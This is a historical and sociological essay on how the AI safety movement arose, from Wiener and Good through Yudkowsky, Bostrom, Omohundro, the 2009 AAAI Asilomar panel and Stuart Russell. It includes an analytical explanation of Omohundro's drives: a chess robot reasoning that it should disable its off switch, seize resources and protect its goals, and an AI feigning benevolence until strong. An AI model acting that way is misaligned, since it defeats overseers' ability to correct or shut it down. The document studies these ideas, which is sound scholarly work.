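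The remoteness of advanced AI probably made it harder to recruit people, but did not make a movement impossible. Good thought in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not exist before the end of the century. In 1970 he added that even a small chance of having one soon was worth discussing, because the effects would be so large. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues made much the same argument for MIRI in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2010), while admitting that nobody knew how to build an AI with human-level intelligence and that earlier researchers had underestimated the difficulty. By then they had an institute, a fellowship programme and an annual conference.

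The early warnings also gave researchers no programme to join. Wiener told his readers to be careful about the purposes they gave machines, but a graduate student could not have turned that into a thesis. In the U.S. News & World Report interview *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, he said the danger was essentially "intellectual laziness", which seems to call for better education more than for research. MIRI's 2010 paper, by contrast, listed projects such as designing programs that can rewrite themselves without changing their goals. This explanation is partly circular, though, because a coherent programme is part of what makes a movement. We would still need to know why nobody wrote one earlier, since Good's account of how a machine could avoid being switched off would have been a reasonable place to start.

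A third explanation, that nobody organised, fits Wiener, Joy and Good in his later years best. Wiener addressed union officials, businessmen and the general public, who could not have changed what AI laboratories worked on. Good proposed an association without founding it, and Joy asked existing institutions to act. None of them seems to have recruited students or colleagues to work on the problem. The first lasting place to argue about it was the Extropians mailing list, which began in 1991. Muehlhauser credits its hundreds of discussions with many of the ideas that Bostrom, Yudkowsky and others later developed in public. Eminent critics could have organised similar discussions by post decades earlier.

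Finally, many people who expected machines to overtake humanity did not object to it. *The Mind of the Machine* quotes Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, wondering whether people could control superior machines, "assuming that we would want to". Hans Moravec, a leading roboticist, wrote in 1988 that intelligent machines threatened human existence, but he thought society had little choice except to continue, because only a rapidly growing culture could survive dangers such as asteroids and new viruses. When Joy took his fears to the computer designer Danny Hillis, Hillis answered that the changes would be gradual and that people would get used to them. Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook had a short section on AI's possible success, but this was not yet a campaign. Turing's talk and Good's 1965 paper also fail the test because they were not complaints.

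### Were these only isolated remarks?

Frickel and Gross could say that isolated remarks do not meet their condition. Their proposition refers to high-status "actors" in the plural, and the four warnings came from people working separately over almost fifty years. It also requires a complaint against a central tendency, which rules out Turing's prediction and Good's one cautious condition.

The defence is much weaker for Wiener. He criticised the uncontrolled use of new machines in public for well over a decade, which is far more than "harboring" a complaint. Good's suggestion of an association was also more than a passing remark. Frickel and Gross could still reply that several eminent people must complain at about the same time, and few others did when Wiener did. But if those people also had to complain together, the condition would already include much of what makes a movement.

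Wiener's case is therefore good evidence that a complaint from a high-status scientist is not enough to start a movement, but it does little to weaken Frickel and Gross's proposition, which is only that such complaints make a movement more likely.

### What later advocates took from the warnings

AI safety borrowed most from Good. MIRI's 2010 paper begins with his 1965 proposal and describes the institute's aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky and colleagues based their complaint on an idea that Good had first used to argue for building AI quickly. They cite Joy mainly to disagree with him, arguing that a treaty to restrict AI would be hard to enforce because of the advantages AI offers, and that well-designed AI could bring enormous benefits, such as eradicating diseases. The paper cites neither Turing nor Wiener.

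Other advocates found Wiener's article after forming similar views. A LessWrong post, *Norbert Wiener's Paper Some Moral and Technical Consequences*, remarks on the striking overlap with themes the site had discussed. Muehlhauser's 2012 timeline includes Turing and Good. When a reader asked what use such history was, he replied that he had seen a remote chance of finding a good idea in the old literature that was new to him, but had found none. He also hoped the history would reduce hero worship by showing how many people had contributed to the ideas.

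*Contesting AI Safety* (Wang 2024) traces the concern with existential risk to early cybernetics and quotes Wiener's 1960 article. Wiener did express the worry early, but there is much stronger evidence that Good's 1965 paper influenced the people who built the movement.

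## Who founded AI safety, and what standing did they have?

The people who built AI safety between 2000 and 2013 were mostly outsiders to AI research, but some had scientific training or university posts. Eliezer Yudkowsky left school in the eighth grade. Nick Bostrom was a philosopher who moved to Oxford. Steve Omohundro had been a professor of computer science, and Shane Legg earned a doctorate in machine intelligence in 2008. None of the four was a leading AI researcher at the time. Yudkowsky had the least standing and complained most directly about the field.

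### Yudkowsky, his institute and the blogs

Yudkowsky (born in 1979) stopped going to school because of chronic health problems. He attended neither high school nor college and taught himself. In 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now MIRI, with money from Brian and Sabine Atkins. Its original purpose was to speed up the development of AI, which was already the field's goal. This is another reason not to date AI safety from 2000.

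Yudkowsky then came to worry that future systems could far surpass human intelligence and endanger humanity. He had developed this idea by 2003, when Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, cited his *Creating Friendly AI* on the goal that a superintelligent machine should have. In 2005 the institute began operating in Silicon Valley and turned to identifying and managing these risks. The following year Yudkowsky, Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel started the Singularity Summit, an annual conference that first met at Stanford. Its speakers included the well-known roboticists Rodney Brooks and Sebastian Thrun, though speakers did not necessarily share the institute's views.

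Much of the argument took place online. Yudkowsky had been active on the Extropians mailing list, and in the early 2000s he ran his own list, SL4. From 2006 to 2009 he and the economist Robin Hanson were the main writers on Overcoming Bias, a blog that Bostrom's institute at Oxford sponsored. Hanson was as much a critic as an ally. In late 2008 he and Yudkowsky debated at length on the blog whether an AI could improve its own abilities very quickly, which Hanson doubted. In February 2009 Yudkowsky founded LessWrong, where anyone could post.

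### Bostrom and the Future of Humanity Institute

Bostrom (born in 1973) studied at Gothenburg, Stockholm and King's College London, and received his doctorate from the London School of Economics in 2000. His thesis was about observation selection effects, the biases that arise because we can only observe a world in which we exist. This was a topic in probability and the philosophy of science, with no special connection to AI. But he was already writing about superintelligence as a doctoral student, and published *How Long Before Superintelligence?* in 1998.

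Bostrom worked at Yale before moving to Oxford, and his 2003 paper lists Oxford's Philosophy Faculty as his address. The same year he published *When machines outsmart humans* in the journal *Futures*. The same issue carried five commentaries on it, and he replied in the next with *Taking intelligent machines seriously*. Academics were therefore debating the prospect of machines outsmarting humans in print before he had an institute, although in a journal of futures studies.

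The Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed from 2005, belonged to Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. It studied large questions about humanity's prospects, including AI. Its staff included Anders Sandberg, who had a doctorate in computational neuroscience from Stockholm and wrote with Bostrom about whether a computer could emulate a human brain.

Bostrom's Oxford post is the best evidence that AI safety had a high-status founder, but the dates weaken it. He became director seven years after his first article on superintelligence, and he had already made his name in the institute's subject. If we leave out the standing he gained through the movement, he was a promising young philosopher with a good post and a respected thesis. That gave him some standing in philosophy, but hardly the kind that protects an older professor who dissents.

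### Omohundro and Legg

Omohundro had the strongest scientific record of the four when he became involved. Edge's *Steve Omohundro* lists degrees in physics and mathematics from Stanford, a doctorate in physics from Berkeley and a professorship in computer science at the University of Illinois, where he co-founded a centre for research on complex systems. He also invented several learning algorithms and built systems that learned to read lips and control robots. By 2007 he was no longer a professor and worked through his own company, Self-Aware Systems.

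Steve Omohundro spoke at the Singularity Summit in September 2007 and posted his best-known paper, *The Basic AI Drives*, that November. The paper appeared in the proceedings of the first conference on artificial general intelligence (AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can). He presented it in Memphis in March 2008, in a ten-minute talk at a workshop after the main conference. The people at the meeting already took human-level AI seriously, which was unusual among AI researchers.

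Legg was younger and closer to current AI research. He studied in New Zealand and then at the University of Lugano. Marcus Hutter, who works on the mathematical theory of general intelligence, supervised his thesis there, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008). In November 2010 Legg co-founded the AI company DeepMind in London with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. In a 2011 LessWrong interview, he called AI his number one risk for the century.

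Legg shows that someone inside AI research shared the worry early, but he has a weaker claim than the others to have founded AI safety. Yudkowsky and colleagues recommended papers by Bostrom and Omohundro in MIRI's 2010 overview and did not cite Legg. His main contribution in these years was helping to start a company that made AI more capable, which was also the main direction of AI research.

### Were they outsiders?

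| Person | Training | Post when first involved | Standing in AI | Standing elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Self-taught; no high school or college | Founder of the Singularity Institute (2000) | Almost none outside the small circle working on general intelligence | Little at first; a well-known blogger by 2009 |
| Nick Bostrom | Philosophy; doctorate from the London School of Economics (2000) | Doctoral student (1998); at Oxford by 2003 | None | Rising in philosophy; institute director from 2005 |
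| Steve Omohundro | Physics and mathematics; doctorate from Berkeley | Head of his own company (2007) | Respected former professor, but not a leader of the field | Author of a book on mathematical physics |
| Shane Legg | Computing; doctorate from Lugano (2008) | Doctoral student; company co-founder from 2010 | Junior researcher | Little |

If an insider is someone with a recognised research position in AI, Yudkowsky and Bostrom were clearly outsiders. Omohundro was only partly an outsider, since he had held such a position and still knew the field from within. Legg was a junior insider.

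The common description of the founders as bloggers and philosophers is therefore a little unfair, but correcting it does little to support Frickel and Gross's proposition, which is about high status rather than technical training. A former professor and a new PhD can understand AI as well as anyone and still lack the students, prizes or influence over hiring that would make others in the field take their complaints seriously. Bostrom is the only one of the four whose standing might satisfy the proposition, and he had it in another field.

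### What they complained about

Yudkowsky set out his complaint most fully in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), a chapter in a book that Bostrom and Milan Ćirković edited for Oxford University Press. Yudkowsky (2006) had finished a full draft by the end of August 2006. In the chapter, he used "Friendly AI" to mean both an AI that reliably keeps its benevolent aims and the knowledge needed to build one. He wrote that, as far as he could tell, there were "no existing major works to cite" on the global risks of AI.

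He criticized the whole field of AI. He noted that the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth workshop, which gave AI its name, listed language, creativity and self-improvement among the things machines might soon do, but did not address whether such machines would be safe. Half a century later, he thought, AI researchers still did not see safety as part of their work. He named one exception, the 2003 edition of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, which discussed the intelligence explosion and called for more research.

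He also objected to neural networks, because their designers could not tell how they reached decisions, and to evolutionary programming, which breeds programs by selecting those that perform best. The resulting code usually did what people wanted under the conditions they had tested, but it might also do something else. His worst case was a field with powerful, mature techniques that nobody could make safe without redoing decades of work. This criticism of the central tendency was public and more specific than Wiener's.

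Omohundro (2007) criticised an assumption more than a field. In the abstract of *The Basic AI Drives*, he rejected the idea that AI systems with harmless goals will be harmless. He told his audience at the Memphis conference that his argument applied to all the systems they had discussed there, if those systems became powerful enough. He asked their designers to be careful but did not accuse them of neglecting the problem.

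Bostrom's early position was more mixed. In 2003 he warned that humanity's future might depend on the goals of the first superintelligence. But he concluded that people should develop it "with great care, as soon as possible", because it could help prevent other disasters, such as a war fought with advanced nanotechnology. He was objecting to carelessness while supporting the field's main aim. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) discussed the dangers at much greater length and made the argument familiar to readers who would never have looked at a blog or a conference volume.

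The three shared an argument about why a powerful system would be dangerous unless someone had designed its goals with great care, but they did not yet agree on how fast AI should advance.

### The argument, step by step

A system's intelligence does not determine its goals. Bostrom's 2003 example was a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It might fully understand human values yet have no reason to act on them. In *Superintelligence*, he called the general claim the orthogonality thesis: almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal.

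Omohundro supplied the next step, which is that very different goals give a system similar reasons for action. He defined an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, whatever the goal is and however its makers built it. Economists describe such a system as maximising expected utility:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here *a* is an action, *o* is an outcome, P(o | a) is the probability of that outcome given the action, and U(o) is how much the system values that outcome. For each action, the system adds up the values of all the outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. It then chooses the action with the highest total.

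The transcript of Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gives the example of a robot that values only winning at chess. Suppose (with invented numbers) that it expects to win 1,000 more games if it stays on and none if someone turns it off, and that there is a 10% chance of someone turning it off today. Its expected total is 900 wins. If disabling the off switch would cut the chance of a shutdown to 1%, the expected total would rise to 990, so the robot has a reason to disable the switch. It has this reason even if it does not fear death, because it cannot win games while it is off. The same reasoning applies to nearly any other goal it might have.

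The robot would have other aims for similar reasons. More computing power and energy would help it win more games, so it has a reason to acquire them, and its goal gives it no reason to care whom this hurts. Better algorithms would help in every future game, so it has a reason to rewrite itself. But if it accidentally changed its goal while doing so, it would win fewer games afterward, so it also has a reason to protect the goal. Bostrom made the same point about a machine with a friendly goal, which would want to stay friendly. Yudkowsky illustrated the point by saying that he would not knowingly take a pill that made him enjoy murder.

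Omohundro allowed for exceptions in which a system might change its goals, such as when they referred to the contents of its own memory or took up too much space to store. He credited a third exception to Carl Shulman, who later worked with MIRI: a system might give itself the goal of taking revenge even when this would leave it worse off, and show this goal to its rivals to deter them from attacking. Omohundro also distinguished a robot whose goal is to win games from one whose goal is a high number in the register that counts its wins. The second robot could change the number directly and stop playing.

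Because people may get the goal slightly wrong, the argument implies a risk of catastrophe. Yudkowsky took his example from the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, who proposed in 2001 that machines learn to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and treat this happiness as their basic value. Yudkowsky asked what would happen if the trained system also counted a tiny picture of a smiley face as a smile. While the system was weak, it could get smiles only by pleasing people, so it would pass every test. Once it was powerful enough, it might find it easier to fill the galaxy with tiny smiley faces.

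Hibbard replied that Yudkowsky's criticism did not apply to reinforcement learning (training by reward) in general. He had also revised his proposal in 2004 so that people's expressions of agreement would correct the machine's idea of happiness. That would help if people could keep correcting the machine, but a system that protects its goals would have a reason to resist correction. Yudkowsky and colleagues added in 2010 that such a system might pretend to be benevolent until it was strong enough to stop pretending.

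The last step is about speed, since a mistake is much worse if there is no time to fix it. Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement leads on average to *k* further improvements and *k* is below 1, the process dies out after about 1/(1 − k) improvements. With *k* at 0.9994, that is about 1,700. With *k* at 1.0006, the expected total has no limit. Steady progress by human researchers could therefore cause a sudden jump when it pushed *k* above 1. Bostrom also thought AI might go from roughly human level to superintelligence in days rather than years.

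Some steps in the argument are more secure than others. Few critics defend the view that intelligence guarantees good behaviour, although Mark Waser argued in 2008 that highly intelligent systems would tend towards ethics. The economist Bryan Caplan (2016) replied to a later version of the argument point by point. He readily agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice", but found some of the other wording too full of jargon to judge.

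Omohundro's argument that goals lead to drives applies to a system that can model the world, including itself, and plan how to change it. It does not apply to a chess program that only ranks moves on a board, because such a program makes no plans about its power switch. Nobody had built a powerful system of the kind he described by 2008, and he did not show that AI research would lead to one, though he thought competition and self-improvement would push research towards it. He also defined the drives as tendencies that appear "unless explicitly counteracted", so his argument supports working on safety but does not show that disaster is certain.

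Speed was the most disputed point, even among friends, as the debate with Hanson shows. Yudkowsky thought a sudden jump was probable but admitted that he could not calculate how likely it was. He also defended assuming one as a precaution, because preparations for a fast change would still be useful if the change was slow, while preparations for a slow change could fail completely if it was fast. This is a good reason to study the fast case, but it is not evidence that the fast case will happen.

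### Checking the group against the definition

The group had a programme for intellectual change by 2006. Yudkowsky had named a field of research, described its central problem (keeping a system's goals stable while it rewrites itself) and argued that the work had to start years before anyone built human-level AI. The programme contained few results, but it was coherent enough to meet the definition.

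It is less clear that the group's practices were contentious. In 2006, Yudkowsky described AI researchers as unaware of Friendly AI rather than opposed to it. But he also wrote that they had a taboo against discussing human-level AI after decades of broken promises. He said they suspected anyone working on Friendly AI of claiming to have a design powerful enough to need it. Anyone who took up the programme therefore broke a norm of the field, even if most researchers were not paying attention.

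The political feature was only weakly present. The group wanted money and talent to go to a problem that AI researchers ignored, and success would have changed what the field rewarded. But few AI researchers stood to lose anything, because the group raised its money from private donors and had hardly any posts in computer science departments to compete for.

Organised collective action is the easiest feature to document. By 2009 there were two institutes, an annual conference and two blogs, linked by the same people. Bostrom cited Yudkowsky in 2003 and later published his chapter. Omohundro spoke at the Summit and thanked Shulman for improving his paper. Yudkowsky thanked thirteen people for comments on his draft, including Bostrom, Hanson and Hibbard, though the draft attacked Hibbard's proposal. Shulman and several others connected with the institute presented papers at a European conference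 on computing and philosophy in July 2009.

It is hard to check whether a movement has a finite life while it is still young. But movements often begin with a bold announcement, and Yudkowsky's writings on Friendly AI would qualify as one. Having a finite life does little to distinguish a movement from any other new group, because almost everything people organise eventually ends or settles down.

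The group mainly wanted to take up a topic that AI researchers had neglected, but it also wanted to change the topic's boundaries. The research that Yudkowsky and colleagues hoped to "seed" in 2010 included work for computer scientists, neuroscientists, economists and people who study arms races, so a philosopher or an economist could contribute without becoming an AI researcher.

### Was there a movement by 2009?

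The best case that AI safety was a movement rests on its organisation and shared purpose. People in California and Oxford were working on the same problem, reading and publishing one another's work, and recruiting newcomers through a conference and a public forum. They all argued that AI research was heading towards danger, and they knew that most of the field did not accept this. The group's small size and lack of technical results do not disqualify it as a movement.

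The best argument against calling this group the founders of AI safety is that they were one faction of a different movement. In 2006 a San Francisco newspaper described the first Singularity Summit as a coming-out party for transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to go beyond human limits. Kurzweil, one of the summit's founders, was famous for welcoming the machines that Yudkowsky feared. Bostrom had wanted superintelligence soon, and Hanson rejected the idea that made the problem urgent, a sudden explosion in machine intelligence. On this view, people excited about the far future had begun to argue about its risks, and AI safety became a separate effort only later.

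Yudkowsky's strategy also counts against an early date. In the 2006 draft he warned that building a movement takes decades, and that history books mostly cover the few that succeed. He preferred a "local" strategy, in which a small team would build the first powerful AI and make it friendly, without having to persuade everyone else. A group with that plan has less need to change what other researchers in the field think.

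As late as 2024, the law professor Kevin Frazier questioned in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain* whether AI safety was a movement or just a collection of people with somewhat vague concerns. But he was asking whether it could mobilise the public, which an intellectual movement does not have to do.

The case for a movement by 2009 seems somewhat stronger. Movements often grow out of older ones, and their members often disagree about important questions. Yudkowsky preferred a small team, but he also wanted the wider field to prepare for safe AI, and he spent years writing for the public. The case is weakest on resistance, because most AI researchers had not heard enough about the group to oppose it. The movement existed by 2009 if breaking a field's taboo is enough, but if the field also has to push back, the date depends on when its leading researchers began to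 answer.

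## How did leading AI researchers first respond?

Leading AI researchers first responded as a group in 2009, when a panel of 25 considered whether people might lose control of intelligent machines and was sceptical overall. Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, had commissioned the study in 2008 as president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's oldest scientific society. He chaired the panel with Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell.

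### The panel

Horvitz was responding partly to pressure from outside the field. He told The New York Times in *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009) that AI researchers would eventually have to make some kind of statement, given "the rising voice of the technorati" and of people worried about intelligent machines. He also compared some technologists' ideas to the Rapture, the Christian belief that God will carry the faithful up to heaven. The article described the appeal of Ray Kurzweil's predictions in Silicon Valley and did not mention Yudkowsky, Bostrom or Omohundro. But Grosz and Stone later recalled in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact* (2018) that Horvitz intended the panel mostly as the field's own reflection on the state of AI.

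From the start, AAAI asked the panel to review and respond to the concern about loss of control as part of its task. AAAI cited Good's intelligence explosion and Vernor Vinge's "singularity", the point at which smarter-than-human machines would end the human era.

As a group, the members had very high standing in AI. Tom Mitchell was a professor at Carnegie Mellon, Barbara Grosz and David Parkes were at Harvard, and Tom Dietterich later became president of AAAI. David McAllester, Milind Tambe and David Waltz each led part of the work. The other members, apart from the two chairs, were Margaret Boden, Craig Boutilier, Greg Cooper, Tom Dean, Oren Etzioni, Toru Ishida, Sarit Kraus, Alan Mackworth, Sheila McIlraith, Andrew Ng, Edwina Rissland, Diana Spears, Peter Stone, Sebastian Thrun, Manuela Veloso and Michael Wellman.

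In *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Wallach and Allen (2009) found it interesting that nobody from the machine ethics community took part. They belonged to that community and had written a book on building machines that make moral decisions. Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Omohundro and Legg were not on the panel either, although one panel member, Thrun, had spoken at the Singularity Summit.

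The 25-member panel worked in three subgroups. McAllester chaired the one on the pace of AI, concerns about AI and how to control it. Tambe's subgroup looked at advances that might be disruptive in the shorter term, and Waltz's looked at ethical and legal questions. After several months of discussion by email and phone, the panel met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast.

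Horvitz and Selman chose Asilomar partly because biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different organisms). But in their interim report that August, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009), they warned against taking the comparison too far. The biologists had recently paused some experiments and urgently needed to decide what to do next, whereas AI researchers openly called their field's progress somewhat disappointing.

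### What the panel concluded

The panel doubted that an intelligence explosion or a singularity would occur, or that people would lose control of intelligent systems on a large scale. McAllester's subgroup suggested telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. It also wanted to draw people's attention back to shorter-term problems they could do something about.

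But the panel's members agreed on the value of more research into how to understand and verify the full range of behaviour of complex systems, so that fewer of them would behave unexpectedly. Some also wanted researchers to define "intelligence explosion" better and study how likely the different versions were. Yudkowsky and his colleagues were asking for similar research, but the panel did not consider it urgent.

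The other two subgroups discussed problems that seemed nearer, including computer viruses that could learn about their victims, systems that could explain their reasoning, legal liability for a machine's mistakes, and robots that appear to have feelings. Mitchell told The New York Times that the meeting had made him want to be more outspoken, particularly about the vast amounts of personal data that companies and others were collecting. So an eminent insider did leave Asilomar with a complaint, but it was mainly about data collection rather than about making AI more capable without keeping it under control.

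Horvitz and Selman described the fear of losing control as a concern of lay people and blamed science fiction novels and films for spreading it. They named Kurzweil as the best-known optimist. The panel reviewed earlier writings on the intelligence explosion, but the interim report does not discuss Omohundro's argument that almost any goal would give a capable system reasons to gain resources and avoid being switched off. That argument does not depend on an intelligence explosion, so the panel's scepticism about an explosion does not answer it.

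### Why the panel matters to the test

It is usually hard to show that eminent people had no complaint, because most of them never say anything either way. In this case, the field's main scientific society asked 25 leading researchers to consider the danger, and they collectively declined to raise the alarm. They answered publicly in 2009, at the end of the period in which AI safety most plausibly emerged. Their answer is therefore strong evidence that the movement began without the backing of high-status insiders. At least these 25 cannot have withheld their backing because they were unaware of the issue.

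This does not refute Frickel and Gross, because their proposition is about likelihood and also allows for people who are eminent in other fields. The weakest part of the case that AI safety was already a movement was the evidence of resistance from the field, and the panel strengthens it. Leading researchers were resisting, though politely, when they recommended telling the public that the group's main worry was unlikely to come true. However, they seem to have been responding to Kurzweil and Hollywood more than to a small institute in California.

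### The search for the panel's reasons

The interim report gave the panel's conclusions but hardly any of its reasons. LessWrong readers looked for an explanation and found none. One of them emailed McAllester to ask whether there had been progress in "sharing the rationale", as his own subgroup had recommended. McAllester replied that many people had supported the report's wording. He personally thought that nobody should dismiss the possibility of "an AI chain reaction" in the next few decades, and said he was trying his hardest to cause one.

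McAllester had said much the same to the computer scientist Lance Fortnow soon after the meeting became public. Fortnow (2009) reports in *The Singularity* that McAllester expected that a computer would eventually improve itself, and that the improved version would do so again. McAllester would not commit to a date but thought the singularity could come within a couple of decades. Fortnow thought it would never happen, because he believed human reasoning goes beyond anything a machine can do.

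So McAllester, who chaired the subgroup that recommended reassuring the public, disagreed with the reassurance. But like Good in 1965, he predicted the chain reaction and had no complaint about it, because he wanted it to happen. He was therefore not a hidden supporter of AI safety, and he doesn't satisfy the proposition even on its loosest reading, which requires only a private complaint.

The panelists may have disagreed more than the interim report suggests. Horvitz (2016), *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, a set of slides, lists "Differences on concerns on rise of superintelligence" among the panel's longer-term findings. Horvitz wrote this seven years later, when the worry had become more respectable, so he may have given the dissent more weight than it had at the time. But the 2009 report's phrase "overall skepticism" is also consistent with a minority having been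 concerned.

There is no sign that the panel published a final report, which might have settled the matter. The 2012 reprint of the interim report described it as still to come, and AAAI's page on the panel has only the chairs' report and some slides. The reprint included two replies. The AI researcher Itamar Arel wrote that simply dismissing human-level AI might prove a historic mistake. Vinge was more relaxed. He agreed with the panel that better collaboration between people and machines was important, and he expected more and more people to work on the singularity, mostly for happy reasons.

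### An exception in the leading textbook

Some eminent AI researchers did take notice of the early advocates. The third edition of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the field's dominant textbook, came out within months of the interim report and discussed Yudkowsky's and Omohundro's 2008 papers. Two transcriptions of the passage, MIRI's *Russell and Norvig on Friendly AI* (2013) and a LessWrong post, *AGI and Friendly AI in the dominant AI textbook*, agree almost word for word.

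Russell and Norvig first mentioned Friendly AI on page 27 and returned to it near the end of the book, in a section on the ethics and risks of AI. They covered five risks, such as unemployment, in a paragraph or two each, but gave three and a half pages to a sixth, that the success of AI might mean the end of the human race. One of their examples was a system told to minimise human suffering, whose best option would be to kill everyone because people will always find some way to suffer.

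They credited Yudkowsky with the idea that designers should build in friendliness from the start while recognising that their designs may be flawed and that the system will change as it learns. They thought fixed values would not be enough, because a powerful AI built in 1800 with the morals of the time would now be fighting to bring back slavery. They took from Omohundro the lesson that even a chess program needs safeguards if it can learn and alter itself.

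Some LessWrong readers thought Russell and Norvig had misread Yudkowsky. Their textbook presents the challenge as one of "mechanism design", meaning rules and checks and balances that would keep AI systems friendly as they evolve. One commenter was fairly sure that Yudkowsky did not think this was the difficulty. Another was pleased and called the passage the biggest boost to Friendly AI's legitimacy they could think of.

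The passage shows that a self-taught writer could get the attention of two of the field's best-known authors, but it was not yet a complaint about the direction of AI research. In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) recalled that when the third edition appeared, the people who worried about superhuman AI were "mostly outsiders rather than mainstream AI researchers". He wrote that he became convinced in 2013 that the problem might be the most important one facing humanity.

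### Selman's explanation

In his slides *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman later wrote that the panel's members felt AI needed careful study but no urgent action. He said the warnings "came from outside AI" and the members found them too alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped". Five years later, he added, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds.

The slides are undated but almost certainly date from January 2015. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists Selman as speaking on 4 January in a session with the same title as his slides, and links to his talk. A week later, Galef (2015), in *AI Conference*, reported that most of the speakers had posted their talks. This was almost six years after Asilomar, so Selman's "5 years" was approximate.

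Selman attributed the change mainly to machine perception, which was finally starting to work after more than 50 years. AI researchers had developed many reasoning and planning techniques that assumed the system would get information about its surroundings from something else. Robots could not really see or hear, and even Stanley, the self-driving car that Thrun worked on, drove "blind" in 2005. Once systems could perceive the world, researchers could use all those older techniques. Selman also pointed to deep learning (training neural networks with many layers), which had needed far more computing power and data than researchers had in the 1980s. He admitted that the field had not expected this advance.

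### Standing, arguments or progress?

The advocates' low standing probably affected who was on the panel and which version of the worry it answered. Selman's remark that the warnings came from outside AI suggests that their origin counted against them. But low standing cannot be the whole explanation. Bill Joy was a leading figure in computing, yet Mitchell arrived at Asilomar thinking Joy's predictions were far off. McAllester had standing in AI and a seat on the panel, but his view did not prevail.

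The panel may also have found the arguments weak. The members who wanted a clearer definition of "intelligence explosion" had a reasonable concern, since even the early advocates disagreed most about its speed. But the panel published too little of its reasoning to show which arguments it had considered. Weak arguments could explain the later change of mind only if the arguments had since improved. They did improve somewhat with the publication of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2014. Yet Selman, who spoke in the same session as Bostrom, only gave reasons for the change that concerned AI's progress.

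Slow progress is the best-supported explanation. Horvitz and Selman mentioned the field's disappointing pace in 2009, so Selman did not invent the reason afterwards. Arel, a critic of the panel, also thought its report reflected disappointment at the lack of a breakthrough. Alon Halevy, a University of Washington computer scientist who was not on the panel, similarly thought that building even a reasonably intelligent system would be so hard that making it friendly would be relatively easy.

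Researchers who still thought general AI was far off also stayed sceptical for longer. Horvitz's panel led to a recurring study at Stanford, the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence. In a memo of the same name for the study, Horvitz (2014) listed loss of control as a research topic. But the study's first report, in 2016, found no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat to humankind. Stone chaired the group that wrote it, and its members included Etzioni, Kraus, Parkes and Tambe, who had also been on the 2009 panel. In 2018, Grosz and Stone still called general-purpose AI "science fiction".

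Slow progress was a good reason not to be alarmed in 2009. It was a weaker reason to tell the public that disaster was unlikely, because progress could speed up, and Selman later conceded that it had. A more eminent advocate might have got a seat on the panel, but probably would not have changed its conclusion while machines still could not see or hear.

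## How did the complaint enter AI research between 2013 and 2016?

The complaint entered AI research mainly through Stuart Russell, one of the field's most eminent insiders. By 2013 he was convinced that superhuman AI might be the most important question facing humanity. He began to speak about it in public, and in January 2015 he drafted an open letter that thousands of people signed. In 2016 six younger researchers published a list of safety problems that could be studied in existing machine-learning systems. Frickel and Gross's proposition fits AI safety well if the movement began in these years, but Russell and the younger researchers may only have joined a movement that already existed.

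### Was Russell a convert?

Russell had high status in AI long before he took up the cause. He had been a professor at Berkeley since the mid-1980s and shared the Computers and Thought Award, a major AI prize, in 1995. More than 1,300 universities have used the textbook he wrote with Peter Norvig. The Bennett School's *Stuart Russell* also lists an OBE and the BBC's Reith Lectures, but these came later, in 2021.

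Russell was only partly a convert, if conversion means publicly moving from discounting AI's catastrophic risks to treating them as urgent, because he had wondered about the consequences of success since his early years at Berkeley. He traces the question to David Lodge's novel *Small World*, in which a young literary theorist asks a panel of famous critics what would follow if everyone agreed with them. The critics are dismayed, because they had been more interested in winning arguments than in finding the truth. Russell thought one could ask the leading figures in AI something similar, since they wanted to build machines as intelligent as people and hardly considered what would happen if they succeeded.

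The first edition of the textbook, in 1995, ended with a section called "What If We Do Succeed?". It mentioned good and bad outcomes but came to no firm conclusion. Russell later told Quanta Magazine (*Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer*, 2015) that people in AI had not been thinking much about the question, probably because success was too far away. The second and third editions said more about the dangers, as Yudkowsky and LessWrong readers noticed.

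So Russell did not have to abandon a sceptical position in 2013. He changed his mind about how urgent the problem was and about what he was prepared to say about his own field. His textbook had ended with a question rather than a complaint, and for most of those 18 years he worked on making AI more capable, as his colleagues did.

Progress in AI is the most likely reason for the change. Deep learning began to produce dramatic advances in speech recognition, computer vision and translation around 2011. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk* (2014) summarises an online comment in which Russell wrote that senior researchers had become considerably more optimistic over the previous few years, and that people should be correspondingly more concerned. Selman gave much the same reason for the wider change of mind after the 2009 panel.

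### How he went public

Russell first presented his ideas in public in November 2013, at the Dulwich Picture Gallery in London, to an audience of mostly retired people with no scientific training. He listed five candidates for the biggest event in the future of humanity, including human extinction, a cure for ageing and a visit from a superior alien civilisation, and argued that the biggest would be superintelligent AI. If aliens announced that they would arrive in 30 to 50 years, he said, there would be pandemonium, but the response to the expected arrival of superintelligent AI had been "underwhelming".

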